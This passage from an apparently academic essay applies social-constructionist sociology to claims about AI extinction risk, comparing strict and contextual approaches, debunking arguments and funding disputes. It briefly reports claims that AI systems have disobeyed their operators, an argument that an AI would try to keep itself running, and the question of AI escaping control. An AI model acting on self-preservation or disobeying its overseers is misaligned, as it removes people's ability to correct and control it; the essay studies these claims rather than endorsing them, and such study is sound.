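The three texts may not be about the same problem. Someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could have signed the 2023 statement. Richards and colleagues argue mainly against the idea of a rogue superintelligence. Lewis begins with "an existential threat to the human race", but his best example of exaggerated fear leading to bad policy is the fear of unemployment.

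A strict analyst can try to let the participants connect the texts. Richards and colleagues quote the statement, so they evidently think they are answering it. Lewis doesn't mention it, so an analyst who sets his article beside it has to decide that "existential threat" and "risk of extinction" are close enough in meaning. That judgement doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous, but it affects the results. If the analyst includes every text about AI and jobs, for example, the dispute will look much more like an ordinary argument over economic policy.

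Choosing a larger corpus requires more such decisions. *Construction of Modern Social Problems*, a conference paper, applies Ibarra and Kitsuse's idioms, counterrhetorics, motifs and styles to 213 sources, 111 from authorities and 102 from non-governmental organisations. To compare the two groups, the researchers first had to accept as fact which organisations belonged in each. Classifying organisations this way could be contentious in a study of AI. Researchers who classed a safety institute as "advocacy" and a university laboratory as "science" would have taken a position before reading the texts.

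Puddephatt finds similar assumptions in a 2012 study that Pawluch herself wrote with Michael Adorjan and others. They traced how people extended the term "Stockholm syndrome" from hostages who defend their captors to battered women, cult members and even pets. They took no position on whether the syndrome exists, but they stated where the term came from, charted its spread using the databases Factiva and LexisNexis, and concluded that people use it to dismiss views they can't understand. Puddephatt admires the study and thinks these factual claims are its best part.

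He also asks why sociologists should trust an interview transcript as evidence of what someone claims but not statistics as evidence of a youth crime rate. Researchers draw inferences from both kinds of record, and both can be wrong. This is a good argument against treating claims as an especially safe kind of fact. It is weaker against a sociologist who brackets AI risk simply because people dispute it but not what the 2023 statement said.

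In a 2019 article, Pawluch accepted that perfect strictness is impossible and defended a "stricter" practice, in which researchers keep their assumptions about the condition that claims describe to a minimum and know which ones they are making. She argues, mostly on practical grounds, that researchers who work this way are less likely to get caught up in the political agendas they study, and that Spector and Kitsuse's questions about what people claim and how they claim it still leave much to study. Her approach treats strictness as a matter of degree, which seems more sensible than an absolute rule that everyone breaks.

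Puddephatt himself suggests that sociologists be agnostic only where the participants disagree. He cites Jerry Williams's study of oil fracking and earthquakes in Texas. Everyone agreed that both had increased, so Williams could accept this and remain agnostic about whether one caused the other. A sociologist could similarly accept that AI systems have become more capable and remain agnostic about whether they could kill everyone.

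But people also disagree about which questions are open. Lewis doesn't think there is a serious question about extinction, and some advocates think the danger is already beyond reasonable doubt. A sociologist who says "experts disagree, so I take no view" implies that both are overconfident. This is a much weaker judgment than saying who is right, but it is still a judgment. A perfectly strict analyst would have to report the disagreement without treating it as a reason for anything.

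### The charge of political irrelevance

Many sociologists object to strict constructionism more for its detachment than for its logic. Dello Buono (2018), in *Social Constructionism in Decline*, describes it as a "subjectivistic explanation" of social problems that has fallen into crisis. As president of the Society for the Study of Social Problems, he had already called on his colleagues to move beyond it because it couldn't address capitalism and the other material forces behind people's troubles. Puddephatt quotes him criticizing its "docile and politically useless attitude of detached reflexivity".

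Nichols (2019), in *Editor's Introduction*, reports that critics increasingly regard constructionists as morally compromised as well as mistaken. He sketches a rebuttal that treats the critics' own terms as claims. "Exploitation" and "domination", he says, are matters of interpretation, and what one person calls exploitative, such as marriage or a private business, another may find fulfilling. This rebuttal works reasonably well for terms that contain a moral judgement but badly for "extinction", since people who disagree about almost everything else would agree on whether everyone had died. The AI dispute leaves room for interpretation mainly in how likely extinction is and how much people should give up to prevent it.

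Kate Burningham and Geoff Cooper give a better reply, for AI at least, in a 1999 article that Puddephatt discusses. They argue that agnosticism may be the more ethical position while a scientific dispute is unsettled, because a sociologist who takes sides early, for example on genetically modified food, could turn out to have backed the wrong one. Puddephatt adds the case of Joseph Weber, who claimed around 1970 to have detected gravitational waves. Other physicists rejected his claim, but in 2016 a much larger project announced that it had found such waves. Physicists still think Weber's own readings were wrong, so the later discovery vindicates him less than it might seem to. Agnosticism about AI also has a drawback that agnosticism about Weber did not, since nobody was in danger while physicists argued about his detector.

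Activists may find the detached analyst's work useful anyway. Ibarra and Kitsuse devised the list of counterrhetorics to describe how people argue, but Hudson recommended it as a better way of thinking about "state-corporate rhetoric and agenda denial", meaning how powerful organisations keep issues from getting attention and avoid acting on them. A campaigner against AI companies could easily use the table above as a checklist of excuses. An industry lobbyist could quote a study that found "calamity rhetoric" in the 2023 statement, and few legislators would know that the phrase is a technical term that doesn't indicate whether the calamity is real.

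So a strict analyst can maintain neutrality of statement, apart from the small judgments involved in choosing texts, but has little control over neutrality of effect. Neutrality of method is fairly secure as long as the analyst only describes, because the signatories' sentence contains the same idioms whether or not AI ever kills anyone.

The analyst also gives up the chance to correct plain errors or omissions. Lewis says that a pundit who predicted tens of millions of Covid-19 deaths was wrong, because the disease killed 7 million people over three years. But 7 million is roughly the number of deaths that governments officially reported. The World Health Organization estimated that there were nearly 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone, which makes the pundit look much less foolish. The analyst also cannot point out that Richards and colleagues, who said that AI sometimes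 fails to make critical logical inferences, were writing in 2023 about far weaker systems than today's, or ask what evidence the signatories had.

### Why the warnings spread

Describing how people make a claim is easier than explaining why it succeeds. *Three Versions of Constructionism and their Reliance on Social Conditions* argues that strict constructionists cannot ground their analyses in evidence without referring to social conditions. That seems too sweeping, since comparing the three texts required very little beyond the texts themselves. The criticism is much stronger when applied to explanations of why claims succeed.

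For well over a decade before 2023, people had been warning that AI might wipe out humanity, in much the same idioms of endangerment and calamity. If the language hardly changed, it can't by itself explain why so many more people listened in 2023. The brevity of the 2023 statement may have helped, but someone could have written an equally short one in 2013. The fame the signatories had gained in their careers probably mattered more, and no reader could learn about that from the sentence they signed.

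The participants offer their own explanations. Richards and colleagues attribute the frenzy to the release of systems such as ChatGPT. Lewis points to the internet, commercial competition for attention, and a loss of faith in democratic government after the 9/11 attacks, the 2008 financial crisis and several lost wars. A strict analyst can report these explanations and note that most of Lewis's causes long predate 2023. But deciding between them requires evidence from outside the texts, such as whether people who had tried ChatGPT by the spring of 2023 became more worried than people who had not.

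## Contextual constructionism: using evidence about the conditions

Contextual constructionists will look outside the texts for evidence of why a claim spread. They can also correct plain errors, such as James Lewis's figure for Covid-19 deaths, which is too low. The American sociologist Joel Best has defended this approach since 1989. He thinks sociologists should study claims in their setting and use any evidence about the condition the claims describe.

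Best (2018) objects to strict constructionism in *Constructionist Studies of Social Problems*, arguing that nobody can write about social life without making assumptions about reality, because words carry them. He adds that anyone who carefully inspects a supposedly strict study will find ontological gerrymandering in it. Woolgar would agree, but he concluded that sociologists should keep questioning every definition, while Best thinks they should get on with their research.

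After all, Best says, other scientists make such assumptions too. Chemists assume that elements don't change, and astronomers assume that the moon's orbit doesn't either. Neither assumption is strictly true, since radioactive elements decay into others and the moon moves almost four centimetres further away each year. Scientists can ignore these changes when they are too small to matter, and they know when that is because they have measured them. A sociologist who assumes that the danger from AI stayed constant during 2023 has no such measurement.

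In *Social Problems and the Contextual Compromise*, Hier (2019) retells Best's 1993 example, the American alarm about Satanism. By the late 1980s, television talk shows were warning of blood cults that abused children and sacrificed people. A strict constructionist would study what police officers, social workers and journalists said about the cults. Best also wanted to know whether anyone was worshipping Satan, and why the claims appeared in the 1980s rather than the 1960s. Part of his answer was that Americans were already worried about serial murder, missing children and heavy-metal music, and the claims about Satanism fitted easily with those worries.

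Contextualists use evidence about the condition to check whether Satanic cults exist, and evidence about the circumstances in which people made the claims to explain their timing. A sociologist can have plenty of one kind of evidence and none of the other. Cults that regularly killed people would leave bodies and missing-person reports, so police could look for these, and finding none would count against the claim. A catastrophe that AI might cause in 2035 would leave no bodies in 2026, so finding none now does not count against the prediction.

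Best denies that his approach is only for exposing false alarms. "Calling a statement a claim does not discredit it," he wrote in 1989, in a passage that Hier quotes. He also complains of critics who imagine a "vulgar constructionism" in which "socially constructed" simply means false, and who agree that UFO abductions are a socially constructed problem but insist that poverty is a genuine one. Still, sociologists who check claims probably have more to write about when a claim fails, so their published cases may make alarms look less reliable than they are. Harris, in Best and Harris, says that constructionists who decide which claim makes more sense step outside their framework, or at least add an objectivist concern to it, and the second description fits Best's approach well.

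### Taking an AI claim apart

Best divides a claim into grounds, warrants and conclusions, a division he adapted from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of arguments. Platts (2019), in *Analyzing the Social Construction of Media Claims*, explains how he teaches it to students at a community college in Virginia.

Grounds are statements about what the condition is and how bad it is. In the United States they usually include a memorable example, a name for the problem and a statistic. Claimants choose the example for its shock value, so it is rarely typical. They also tend to define the problem broadly so that it looks bigger. Warrants are reasons for doing something about the condition, and they often appeal to a widely held value or to sympathy for vulnerable victims. Conclusions are what the claimant wants done.

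Platts has his students practise the division on a story he wrote about a zombie outbreak. This works because grounds don't have to be true, as long as the audience believes them. A strict constructionist could therefore use the division too, but a contextualist also checks whether the grounds are true.

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement is a poor subject for this, since it consists mostly of a conclusion. It includes no example or statistic, and readers have to infer the warrant from the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Campaigners usually say more. Here is an invented speech in favour of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act:

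"Hundreds of experts have warned that AI could wipe us out. In March the best models failed a reasoning test that people could pass, and by November one of them scored 100%. AI systems have already disobeyed the people running them. There is at least a one in ten chance that superintelligence will kill everyone. You wouldn't put your children on a plane with those odds. Congress should pass this bill."

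| Part of the speech | Role | What a sociologist can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of experts warned | Ground | Who signed, when, and who employed them | What each signatory meant |
| A score of 100% | Ground | The published results | Whether better reasoning makes AI more dangerous |
| Systems disobeyed | Ground | Developers' reports, experiments and news stories | How often it happens |
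| One in ten | Ground | Who gave the estimate, and how | The probability itself |
| The plane | Warrant | Whether listeners find it persuasive | Whether they should |
| Pass the bill | Conclusion | The text of the bill and any votes | Whether it would help |

A contextualist can correct some of this. The speaker left out that the model scored 100% only on the setup adapted for it and did worse on the standard one. Some people who signed the 2023 statement were not AI experts, and others ran companies that sell AI.

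The speaker doesn't mention funding, but an opponent probably would. An opponent who says that rich donors created the alarm with their money is also making a claim, and its grounds are the grants. Foundations publish many of their grants, so the sociologist can find out which organisations received money and what they promised to do with it. To show that the money changed anyone's mind, the opponent would need other evidence, such as opinion polls from before and after the campaigns it paid for.

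Incidents are harder to check than signatures or grants. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm that AI systems have caused or nearly caused, many of them from the press. If its total doubled, the reason might be that the systems had become worse, more people were using them, or journalists had taken more interest. Reports of child abuse pose the same difficulty. A successful campaign about AI would lead people to report more incidents, so a sociologist can't use the total alone to judge whether the campaign was justified.

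### No statistics on extinction

Contextualists usually check a claim about the size of a problem against official statistics, as Reinarman and Levine did with crack cocaine. Puddephatt mentions that analysts also use official rates for car accidents and youth crime. All these statistics count things that have happened many times. AI has never caused human extinction, but that is only weak evidence that it won't.

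Suppose the probability of extinction has been 5% a year since 2023. The probability of surviving three such years is 0.95³, or about 86%. If the risk has been one in a million a year, the probability of surviving is almost 100%. Our survival is therefore only slightly better evidence for the lower risk than for the higher one. The recorded number of extinctions would also be zero whatever the risk, because nobody would survive to record one. A disaster that killed a million people would leave records. AI hasn't caused one of those either, but by the same arithmetic, that is only slight evidence that the risk is low.

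The speaker's "one in ten" must therefore come from somewhere else, such as an analogy, a theory of how AI will develop or someone's judgement. The same is true of an opponent's claim that the risk is practically zero. Surveys can combine the judgements of many AI researchers, but a sociologist who uses the result to assess either estimate is comparing one set of claims with another. The speaker and the opponent could agree about every signature, grant, test score and incident and still disagree about the bill, because they disagree about the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can look up.

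A sociologist can still explain a good deal without that number. Nichols (2015), in *Contextual Understanding in Constructionism*, describes his research on American complaints about Japan. During the Cold War, federal officials played down complaints about Japanese trading practices and stressed that Japan was an important ally. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the same officials complained much more. Nichols could attribute this change to the end of the Cold War without deciding whether Japan traded unfairly. He had to assume that Japan's practices hadn't suddenly become much worse, but trade economists could investigate that.

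Explaining the form of a claim is easier still. In *Beyond Case Studies*, Best (2015) describes "frame extension", in which people apply a familiar way of understanding one problem to another. The signatories of the 2023 statement listed AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which invited readers to think of it as a threat that governments should manage together. This may help explain the statement's appeal, and the explanation doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is or whether the danger has changed.

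### Conditions as causes

Some critics think contextualists haven't understood what they are doing when they bring conditions into an explanation. Thibodeaux's *Three Versions of Constructionism* (2014) criticises strict constructionists for depending on social conditions, and makes the same complaint about the other versions. As Hier summarises it, researchers keep blurring claims and conditions. They say they are studying how people define a problem, and then explain the definition by an election or a recession. Thibodeaux wants them to study such causes openly, by examining the political, economic and social opportunities that allow people to make claims and get a response. Researchers would compare when and where claims became prominent, rather than return to measuring harm as objectivists did.

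Using evidence about the conditions would improve research on AI. If donors caused the alarm about AI, it should have risen earliest and most where they spent their money. If ChatGPT caused it, alarm should have followed the spread of ChatGPT, even in countries where the donors spent nothing. A sociologist could test both predictions without estimating the probability of extinction.

However, a comparison of donors and ChatGPT as possible causes leaves out a third, which is that the danger grew and people noticed. The sociologist has a good reason to leave it out, because nobody can measure the danger. But if the article doesn't say so, readers may think the sociologist tested this cause and ruled it out.

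Hier's more basic objection is that both strict and contextual constructionists have neglected the book that made "social construction" a popular phrase, Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann's *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966). Berger and Luckmann regarded languages, religions and family arrangements as objective because people are born into them and can't wish them away, even though people made them and keep them going. Contextualists, by contrast, often use "objective" to mean facts they can check a claim against. Hier thinks they also risk treating claims as an automatic effect of circumstances, which leaves it unclear what the people making the claims contribute.

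Someone who starts a job in AI policy in 2026 finds the phrase "existential risk" already in use, along with organisations and careers devoted to it. These are objective in Berger and Luckmann's sense, and would be even if there were no risk. Hier is right that a sociologist can't judge them correct or incorrect, any more than anyone can judge Portuguese that way. But whether an AI system could escape its operators' control depends on the system and its safeguards, not on custom. Hier has found a confusion in how contextualists talk about society, but he hasn't shown that they should ignore test results. He also says that Berger and Luckmann don't provide a ready-made method for studying claims.

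### Proposed repairs

Nichols points out that people also construct context. In 1993, law enforcement officers besieged a religious group, the Branch Davidians, at Waco in Texas. The officers seem to have thought they were facing part of a nationwide rise in anti-government militias, while the Davidians thought they were living in the final days of the Earth. Nichols thinks this difference was probably an important reason why more than seventy people died. He advises sociologists to find out what context claimants believe they are acting in, and then to examine their own assumptions about context just as closely. In earlier work, which Puddephatt describes, he called this kind of approach "dialogical" because it treats claims as parts of an exchange in which people react to one another.

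This advice is useful for anyone studying AI. Some advocates believe superintelligence is only a few years away. Some of their opponents believe they are in a race with China, and others believe the warnings are merely the latest panic about a new technology. A sociologist adopts an opponent's view of the context by writing that the warnings arose "amid a wave of hype", or an advocate's by writing that they arose "as AI approached human ability".

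Nichols found that constructionist studies typically use zero to three contexts, and that sociologists have no agreed procedure for choosing them. He notes that Reinarman and Levine attributed the crack scare to politics without saying why they left out other factors, such as the growing availability of drugs. He also suspects that analysts choose contexts that will please their colleagues, and that they fill these contexts with "sociological folk devils" like corporate lobbyists. His approach can show when a sociologist's choice of contexts implies a judgment about whether a claim is true, but it can't establish how likely an AI catastrophe is.

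Jared Del Rosso, who also draws on Latour's actor-network theory, proposes examining the instruments, documents and people that support a claim. Puddephatt illustrates the idea with American elections. An official who says that a count was sound can point to proof of citizenship, ballots, scanners, volunteers, accounting software and recounts. Someone who alleges fraud may have a much shorter chain of evidence. The analyst can distinguish a carefully assembled claim from one made with almost no evidence, without having to declare either true.

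The chain behind the ARC-AGI-3 score is fairly long and includes the tasks, the people who attempted them, the model's answers and the organisation that verified the result. The chain behind "one in ten" may consist of one person's judgement and a newspaper that printed it, and the chain behind "practically zero" is usually just as short. So the method can distinguish the well-documented parts of the speech from the poorly documented part, but it doesn't show which side's estimate is better supported.

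A long chain can also support a false claim. When Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, told the United Nations in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, he presented intercepted conversations, satellite photographs and informants' reports. Investigators later searched the country and found no stockpiles. The analyst therefore has to judge the links as well as count them. Some links only repeat a claim. In *Constructionism and the Textuality of Social Problems*, Del Rosso and Esala (2015) explain that texts make a version of a problem durable and portable, so people far away can use it years later. Every speech and report that repeated the 2023 statement made it better known without adding evidence of the risk.

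Chain-tracing is also biased toward problems that researchers can test directly. They can test hiring software for discrimination by submitting thousands of applications, but they can't do anything similar for extinction. Scholars who think that present harms deserve more attention than future catastrophes would therefore do well in almost any comparison of chains. Such a comparison may fairly rank how well people have documented each problem, but not how serious the problems are.

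Puddephatt's own solution comes from the American pragmatist George Herbert Mead. On this view, people learn about the world and each other by inferring from evidence, so sociologists should make the most accurate statements they can and revise them when experience contradicts them. They may make claims about conditions as well as about claimants, and even suggest compromises, provided they consider all the relevant parties' views.

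Revising statements in this way works well for claims about what AI systems can do. A sociologist who underestimated the models in March could have corrected the mistake by November. It works badly for extinction, because a sociologist who underestimated the risk wouldn't survive the event that revealed the mistake. An estimate that was too high could go uncorrected for decades, since each year without a catastrophe is compatible with a substantial risk. Being allowed to make claims also doesn't give sociologists the knowledge to make them well. Puddephatt himself says that sociologists who studied unresolved scientific controversies couldn't claim the expertise to decide which side was right.

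### What a contextualist can write about AI risk

A contextualist can report who signed a statement, who paid for a campaign and what a model scored, and can correct people who get these facts wrong. They can also point out gaps in arguments, such as inferring a one in ten chance of extinction from a model's score of 100%, or a negligible chance from the absence of disasters so far. If polls show that concern rose after the release of ChatGPT, they can report that and investigate why.

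The sociologist can't say that the public overreacted, because that would mean comparing people's alarm with a danger of unknown size. "The public woke up to the danger" has the same problem. "Awareness of AI risk increased" has it too, though less obviously, because people can only become aware of something that exists. "Concern about AI risk increased" avoids the problem.

Conditional statements are safer. Suppose, generously, that the nearly half a billion dollars Open Philanthropy had spent on developing talent by 2023 eliminated the risk. If the probability of extinction had been one in ten, the expected number of deaths in a world of 8 billion people would have been 800 million, and the money would have prevented them for about 60 cents each. If the probability had been one in a billion, the expected number would have been eight, and preventing them would have cost about $60 million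 each, several times what American regulators normally consider worth spending to prevent a death. A contextualist can publish both calculations but has no evidence for choosing between them.

Checking only the claims that can be tested against evidence can still favour one side. The invented speech contains several factual statements, so a sociologist can find mistakes in it. An opponent who says only that the danger is imaginary gives the sociologist almost nothing to correct, and may therefore look more reliable. A fair study would compare the speech with an equally detailed one against the bill.

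## Whether explaining a belief counts against it

After checking the facts in both speeches, a sociologist might ask why one speaker believes AI could kill everyone and the other doesn't. The answer would probably include friends, employers and donors as well as arguments. Many people would hear such an explanation as a criticism, especially if the sociologist explained only one speaker's belief this way. Sociologists of science have faced this problem since the 1970s, and their best-known response is to explain all beliefs in the same way.

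### Bloor's strong programme

David Bloor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, called this approach the "strong programme". In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), he set four requirements for a sociology of scientific knowledge, which Iseda, in *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, lists:

1. Causality: sociologists look for the conditions that bring beliefs about.
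2. Impartiality: true and false beliefs both need explaining, and so do rational and irrational ones.
3. Symmetry: the same types of cause should explain both.
4. Reflexivity: the explanations must apply to sociology too.

Symmetry requires more than impartiality. A historian who attributes the success of Newton's physics to good arguments and the popularity of astrology to anxiety has explained both, so the account is impartial, but it isn't symmetrical because the causes are of different types.

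According to Shahryari (2021), in *A Tension in the Strong Program*, Bloor objected that philosophers such as Imre Lakatos and Larry Laudan evaluated beliefs first and explained them afterwards, using reasons for the good beliefs and social causes for the bad ones. Laudan made this a rule, under which sociologists could explain only those beliefs that rational merit couldn't. Sociologists who followed that rule would have to decide who was wrong about AI before choosing whom to study, so studying a group would imply that they thought it was wrong. If sociologists explain everyone's beliefs, explaining a belief doesn't imply that it is mistaken.

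Bloor told Briatte (2007), in *Interview with David Bloor*, that critics had misread the symmetry principle, a call for "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs, as a claim that these beliefs are equally valid. The principle presupposes that some beliefs are true and others false. Bloor also rejected the idea that scientists ignore evidence, and his first requirement allows for non-social causes. In Iseda's account, Harry Collins, another sociologist of science, was stricter and wanted sociologists to treat the natural world as though it had no effect on what scientists perceive.

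### When an explanation leaves out the evidence

The physicist Jean Bricmont (1997) argues in *Science studies* that symmetry makes explanations worse. He says people accepted Newton's and Darwin's theories for many historical reasons, but one was that the evidence was good. A sociologist could conceivably explain belief in astrology without mentioning evidence, because there isn't any. To know which kind of case they are studying, sociologists must make some judgement about the science.

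This objection is serious for a study of AI. An article that attributes fear of AI catastrophe to donors, online forums and careers, and never mentions a test result or an argument, looks like an explanation of why people believe in astrology. Its author may have left the evidence out on principle, but readers could reasonably conclude that there was none worth mentioning.

In reply, Collins (1998), in *What's wrong with relativism?*, objected that explaining a scientific agreement by saying that the winning theory was true is circular, because it uses the outcome of an argument to explain how the argument came out. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's movement through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. Dayton Miller later reported movement of 11 kilometres per second and won a prize from the American Association for the Advancement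 of Science. Physicists now think Miller was wrong, but the people who awarded the prize didn't know that.

He is right about truth, but Bricmont was asking about evidence. Miller's contemporaries could read both sets of results, so a historian can say what they read without relying on what physicists learned later. Collins's study of the dispute over Joseph Weber's gravitational waves shows why the evidence matters. Collins reported that physicists judged the rival experiments partly by the experimenters' personalities, nationalities and reputations. According to Iseda, Allan Franklin pointed out in response that others had tried Weber's method of analysis and found nothing, and that Weber had admitted an error in his data. Collins agreed that such reasons were important, though he thought they couldn't settle the matter alone. Someone who had read only the personal reasons would have formed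 a much lower opinion of the physicists.

Sociologists studying AI lose nothing by giving up "because it was true" as an explanation for a belief. A catastrophe in 2035 can't cause anyone's belief in 2026. Only present evidence, such as experiments, incidents and arguments, can do that, and a sociologist can report which evidence people on each side had seen.

Bricmont would want more, since believers in astrology also cite evidence, such as horoscopes that came true. Freedman (2005), in *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain*, suggests a partial answer. She accepts Bloor's view that standards of good reasoning come from society, but she rejects symmetry. She argues that a belief someone adopts because it meets their standards has a different type of cause from one that comes from a grudge or a mind-altering drug. Sociologists can investigate that difference,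 for example by checking whether a researcher who demands controlled experiments from opponents accepts anecdotes from allies. They would learn which researchers reason carefully by their own standards, though careful researchers can still be wrong about AI.

Shahryari sees a related problem in Bloor's argument that reasons are themselves social. If they are, a historian who explains one belief by reasons and another by social pressure has used the same type of cause for both, and Bloor has no grounds to object. The requirement to use "the same types of cause" therefore means little until the sociologist lists them. For AI, the list might be the evidence people had seen, their training, their income and their friends, and the sociologist would have to check each one for both camps.

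### The genetic fallacy and debunking

People commit the genetic fallacy when they endorse or condemn an idea because of its past rather than its present merits, according to Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy*. An example is "Rich donors spread this belief, so it is false." But a belief's origin is sometimes relevant and can even count in its favour. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, imagines believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it.

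Korman and Locke (2021) give an example in which where a belief came from counts against it. Nysha gets her beliefs about Namibia from a book, then discovers that its author had no contact with the country, even indirectly, and made everything up. She should stop believing what she read. Philosophers call her discovery an undercutting defeater, because it takes away her reason for her beliefs without necessarily giving her a reason to believe the opposite. The book could still be right by luck, for example if it says that Namibia has a desert.

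A legitimate debunking argument has to show that people would hold the belief whether or not it was true. In *When and why people think beliefs are "debunked" by scientific explanations*, Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo give the example of a virus that makes people believe sunlight is extremely dangerous. If you learn that you have the virus, you should abandon the belief, since you would hold it however safe sunlight was. The philosopher Guy Kahane calls such a cause an "off-track process". The abstract of his *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* describes such arguments as familiar in many subjects, although philosophers often discuss them in connection with evolution and morality.

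*Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) applies the idea to Freud's claim that belief in God comes from inherited guilt over the killing of a father in prehistoric times. Few scientists accept this explanation, but if it were true, it would undermine the belief, because guilt about a killing has no bearing on whether God exists. An explanation can therefore fail to debunk a belief either because it is false or because it is true but gives no reason to doubt the belief.

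Suppose donors' money did cause most of the concern about AI catastrophe. Whether that counts against the concern depends on why the donors gave it. Charities pay for much of what people hear about malaria, and nobody thinks this makes malaria less real, because the charities are responding to a disease. Similarly, if good evidence persuaded the AI donors, the concern they funded still depends indirectly on that evidence, but it doesn't if they would have given the money regardless, perhaps because they had read a lot of science fiction. Grant records don't show what would have changed the donors' minds.

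Ordinary readers seem to make a rougher version of this distinction. Plunkett and colleagues asked people about explanations from neuroscience and genetics, not sociology, but their results are suggestive. In one experiment, 173 American adults read about a fictional man, Michael, who learns from a scan that a certain brain region was active when he expressed a belief. Participants thought he should become less confident in the belief if activity there usually accompanied false beliefs, but more confident if it merely accompanied beliefs on that subject. In later experiments, participants thought an explanation supported a belief when it involved normal brain functioning, but not when it involved abnormal functioning. If the same holds for social explanations, the words "panic" and "cult" will discredit a belief in a way that "network" won't. Participants were also more willing to accept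 an explanation involving abnormal functioning for their opponents' beliefs than for their own.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Imagine a legislator who thinks there is a 10% probability that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe. She then learns that many experts have issued warnings. She puts the probability of so many warnings at 0.6 if the risk is real and 0.2 if it isn't, so they are three times as likely if it is real. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, her new estimate is

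(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%.

Next, a sociologist shows her that funding and careers would have produced most of the warnings anyway. She raises the 0.2 to 0.5, and her estimate becomes 0.06 / 0.51, or about 12%.

The finding has removed most of the support the warnings gave, but her estimate is still slightly above where it started. If the warnings were just as likely without the risk as with it, she would return to 10%. She could go below 10% only if the warnings were less likely if the risk was real than if it wasn't, and funding gives her no reason to think that.

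The same calculation works for experts who say there is nothing to worry about. Each row of this table starts from 10%.

| What the legislator learns | Probability if the risk is real | Probability if it isn't | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts warn | 0.6 | 0.2 | 25% |
| Experts warn, but most would have anyway | 0.6 | 0.5 | 12% |
| Experts reassure | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4% |
| Experts reassure, but most would have anyway | 0.5 | 0.6 | 8% |

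In the last row, debunking the sceptics makes her more worried, because she had been relying on their reassurance.

These figures concern only the fact that experts spoke, not the arguments they made. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) summarise one such argument, that an AI system would try to keep running whatever its goal was, because it can't achieve anything once it has stopped existing. The legislator may or may not find this convincing, but the source of a philosopher's salary doesn't make it invalid. Money can, however, affect which arguments reach her. If donors paid a hundred people to look for reasons to worry and nobody to look for reasons not to, the arguments she read could all be sound and the collection still one-sided. Looking for the missing arguments would then help her more than discounting the ones she has.

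The sociologist can't look up the 0.5 either, because it depends on what experts would have said if the risk weren't real. Comparing funded experts with similar unfunded ones would help. If the unfunded experts warned just as often, funding would explain less than the legislator had supposed.

### Who gains from each belief

Weiss-Blatt makes the case against the advocates in Techdirt's "2023: The Year Of AI Panic". She writes that Open Philanthropy supplied over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funds. Elon Musk supplied nearly 90% of the funds of the Future of Life Institute, which organised a separate open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. These organisations evidently depended on very few donors and might have done much less without them.

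The shares are weaker evidence about the people who signed. Weiss-Blatt herself says that many signatories of the March letter didn't believe in existential risk and wanted to draw attention to other dangers. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement included academics, politicians and others who don't share technology executives' interests. They also mention that Geoffrey Hinton left Google, saying he was concerned about what AI might do. His departure is hard to explain by a wish for money.

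Community ties may matter more than grants. An advocate whose friends and colleagues all believe in the danger would suffer socially for doubting it. But a close community also passes on evidence, as physicists do at conferences. To show that the ties sustained the belief regardless of whether it was true, a sociologist would need signs that members ignored good counterarguments or drove out the people who made them.

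Sceptics have interests too. While he was Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg expressed doubt about speculative predictions and said AI's current problems deserved full attention. Meta develops AI and would bear the cost of strict controls. Researchers who study biased software or surveillance stand to gain grants and influence if governments put present harms first. None of this shows the sceptics are wrong, and some give reasons that anyone can assess. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, for example, told El País she didn't believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values.

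A third argument is that the laboratories profit from talk of extinction. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, suggested in the magazine Undark in 2023 that companies find it cheaper to discuss a hypothetical threat than to correct bias or protect jobs, and that calling a product powerful enough to end humanity is good marketing. Calo avoided the genetic fallacy, since he thought most signatories of the 2023 statement were sincere and gave a separate reason for judging the risk low. He saw no obvious path from the models of the time to an AI that could defeat every effort to contain it.

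Swoboda and colleagues tested part of this argument and found no evidence that talk of existential risk had increased investment in AI. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the concern. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute. As with Clegg, this is a reason to check their evidence but not to reject it.

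Even if talk of AI catastrophe benefited the laboratories, that might not be why they engaged in it. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) doubts that executives planned it at a secret meeting. He thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked and pushed ahead. He contrasts them with the American cigarette companies, which met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research, and with the nuclear industry, which always played down the risk of accidents.

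Kayser-Bril uses profit to explain both the cigarette makers' denials and the laboratories' warnings. This contrast weakens the argument as a debunking. If companies normally minimise the dangers of their products, a company that warns about its own deserves extra credence. Showing that the laboratories gain from warnings would remove that extra credence, but it wouldn't turn the warnings into evidence of safety. The argument also leaves the interest itself unexplained, which was Woolgar's complaint about such explanations in 1981. An interest that could have produced either denials or warnings doesn't explain why a company chose one, unless the sociologist can also show what each choice would have cost it.

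## Studies of texts about AI risk

Researchers who study documents don't have to guess what a donor or an executive was thinking, and others can check their interpretations against the same texts. Several have studied papers, forum posts and news articles about AI catastrophe. Most of their findings would hold whether or not the danger is real, but the researchers also make judgments about the danger, sometimes in the same sentence as a finding.

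### A review of 81 papers

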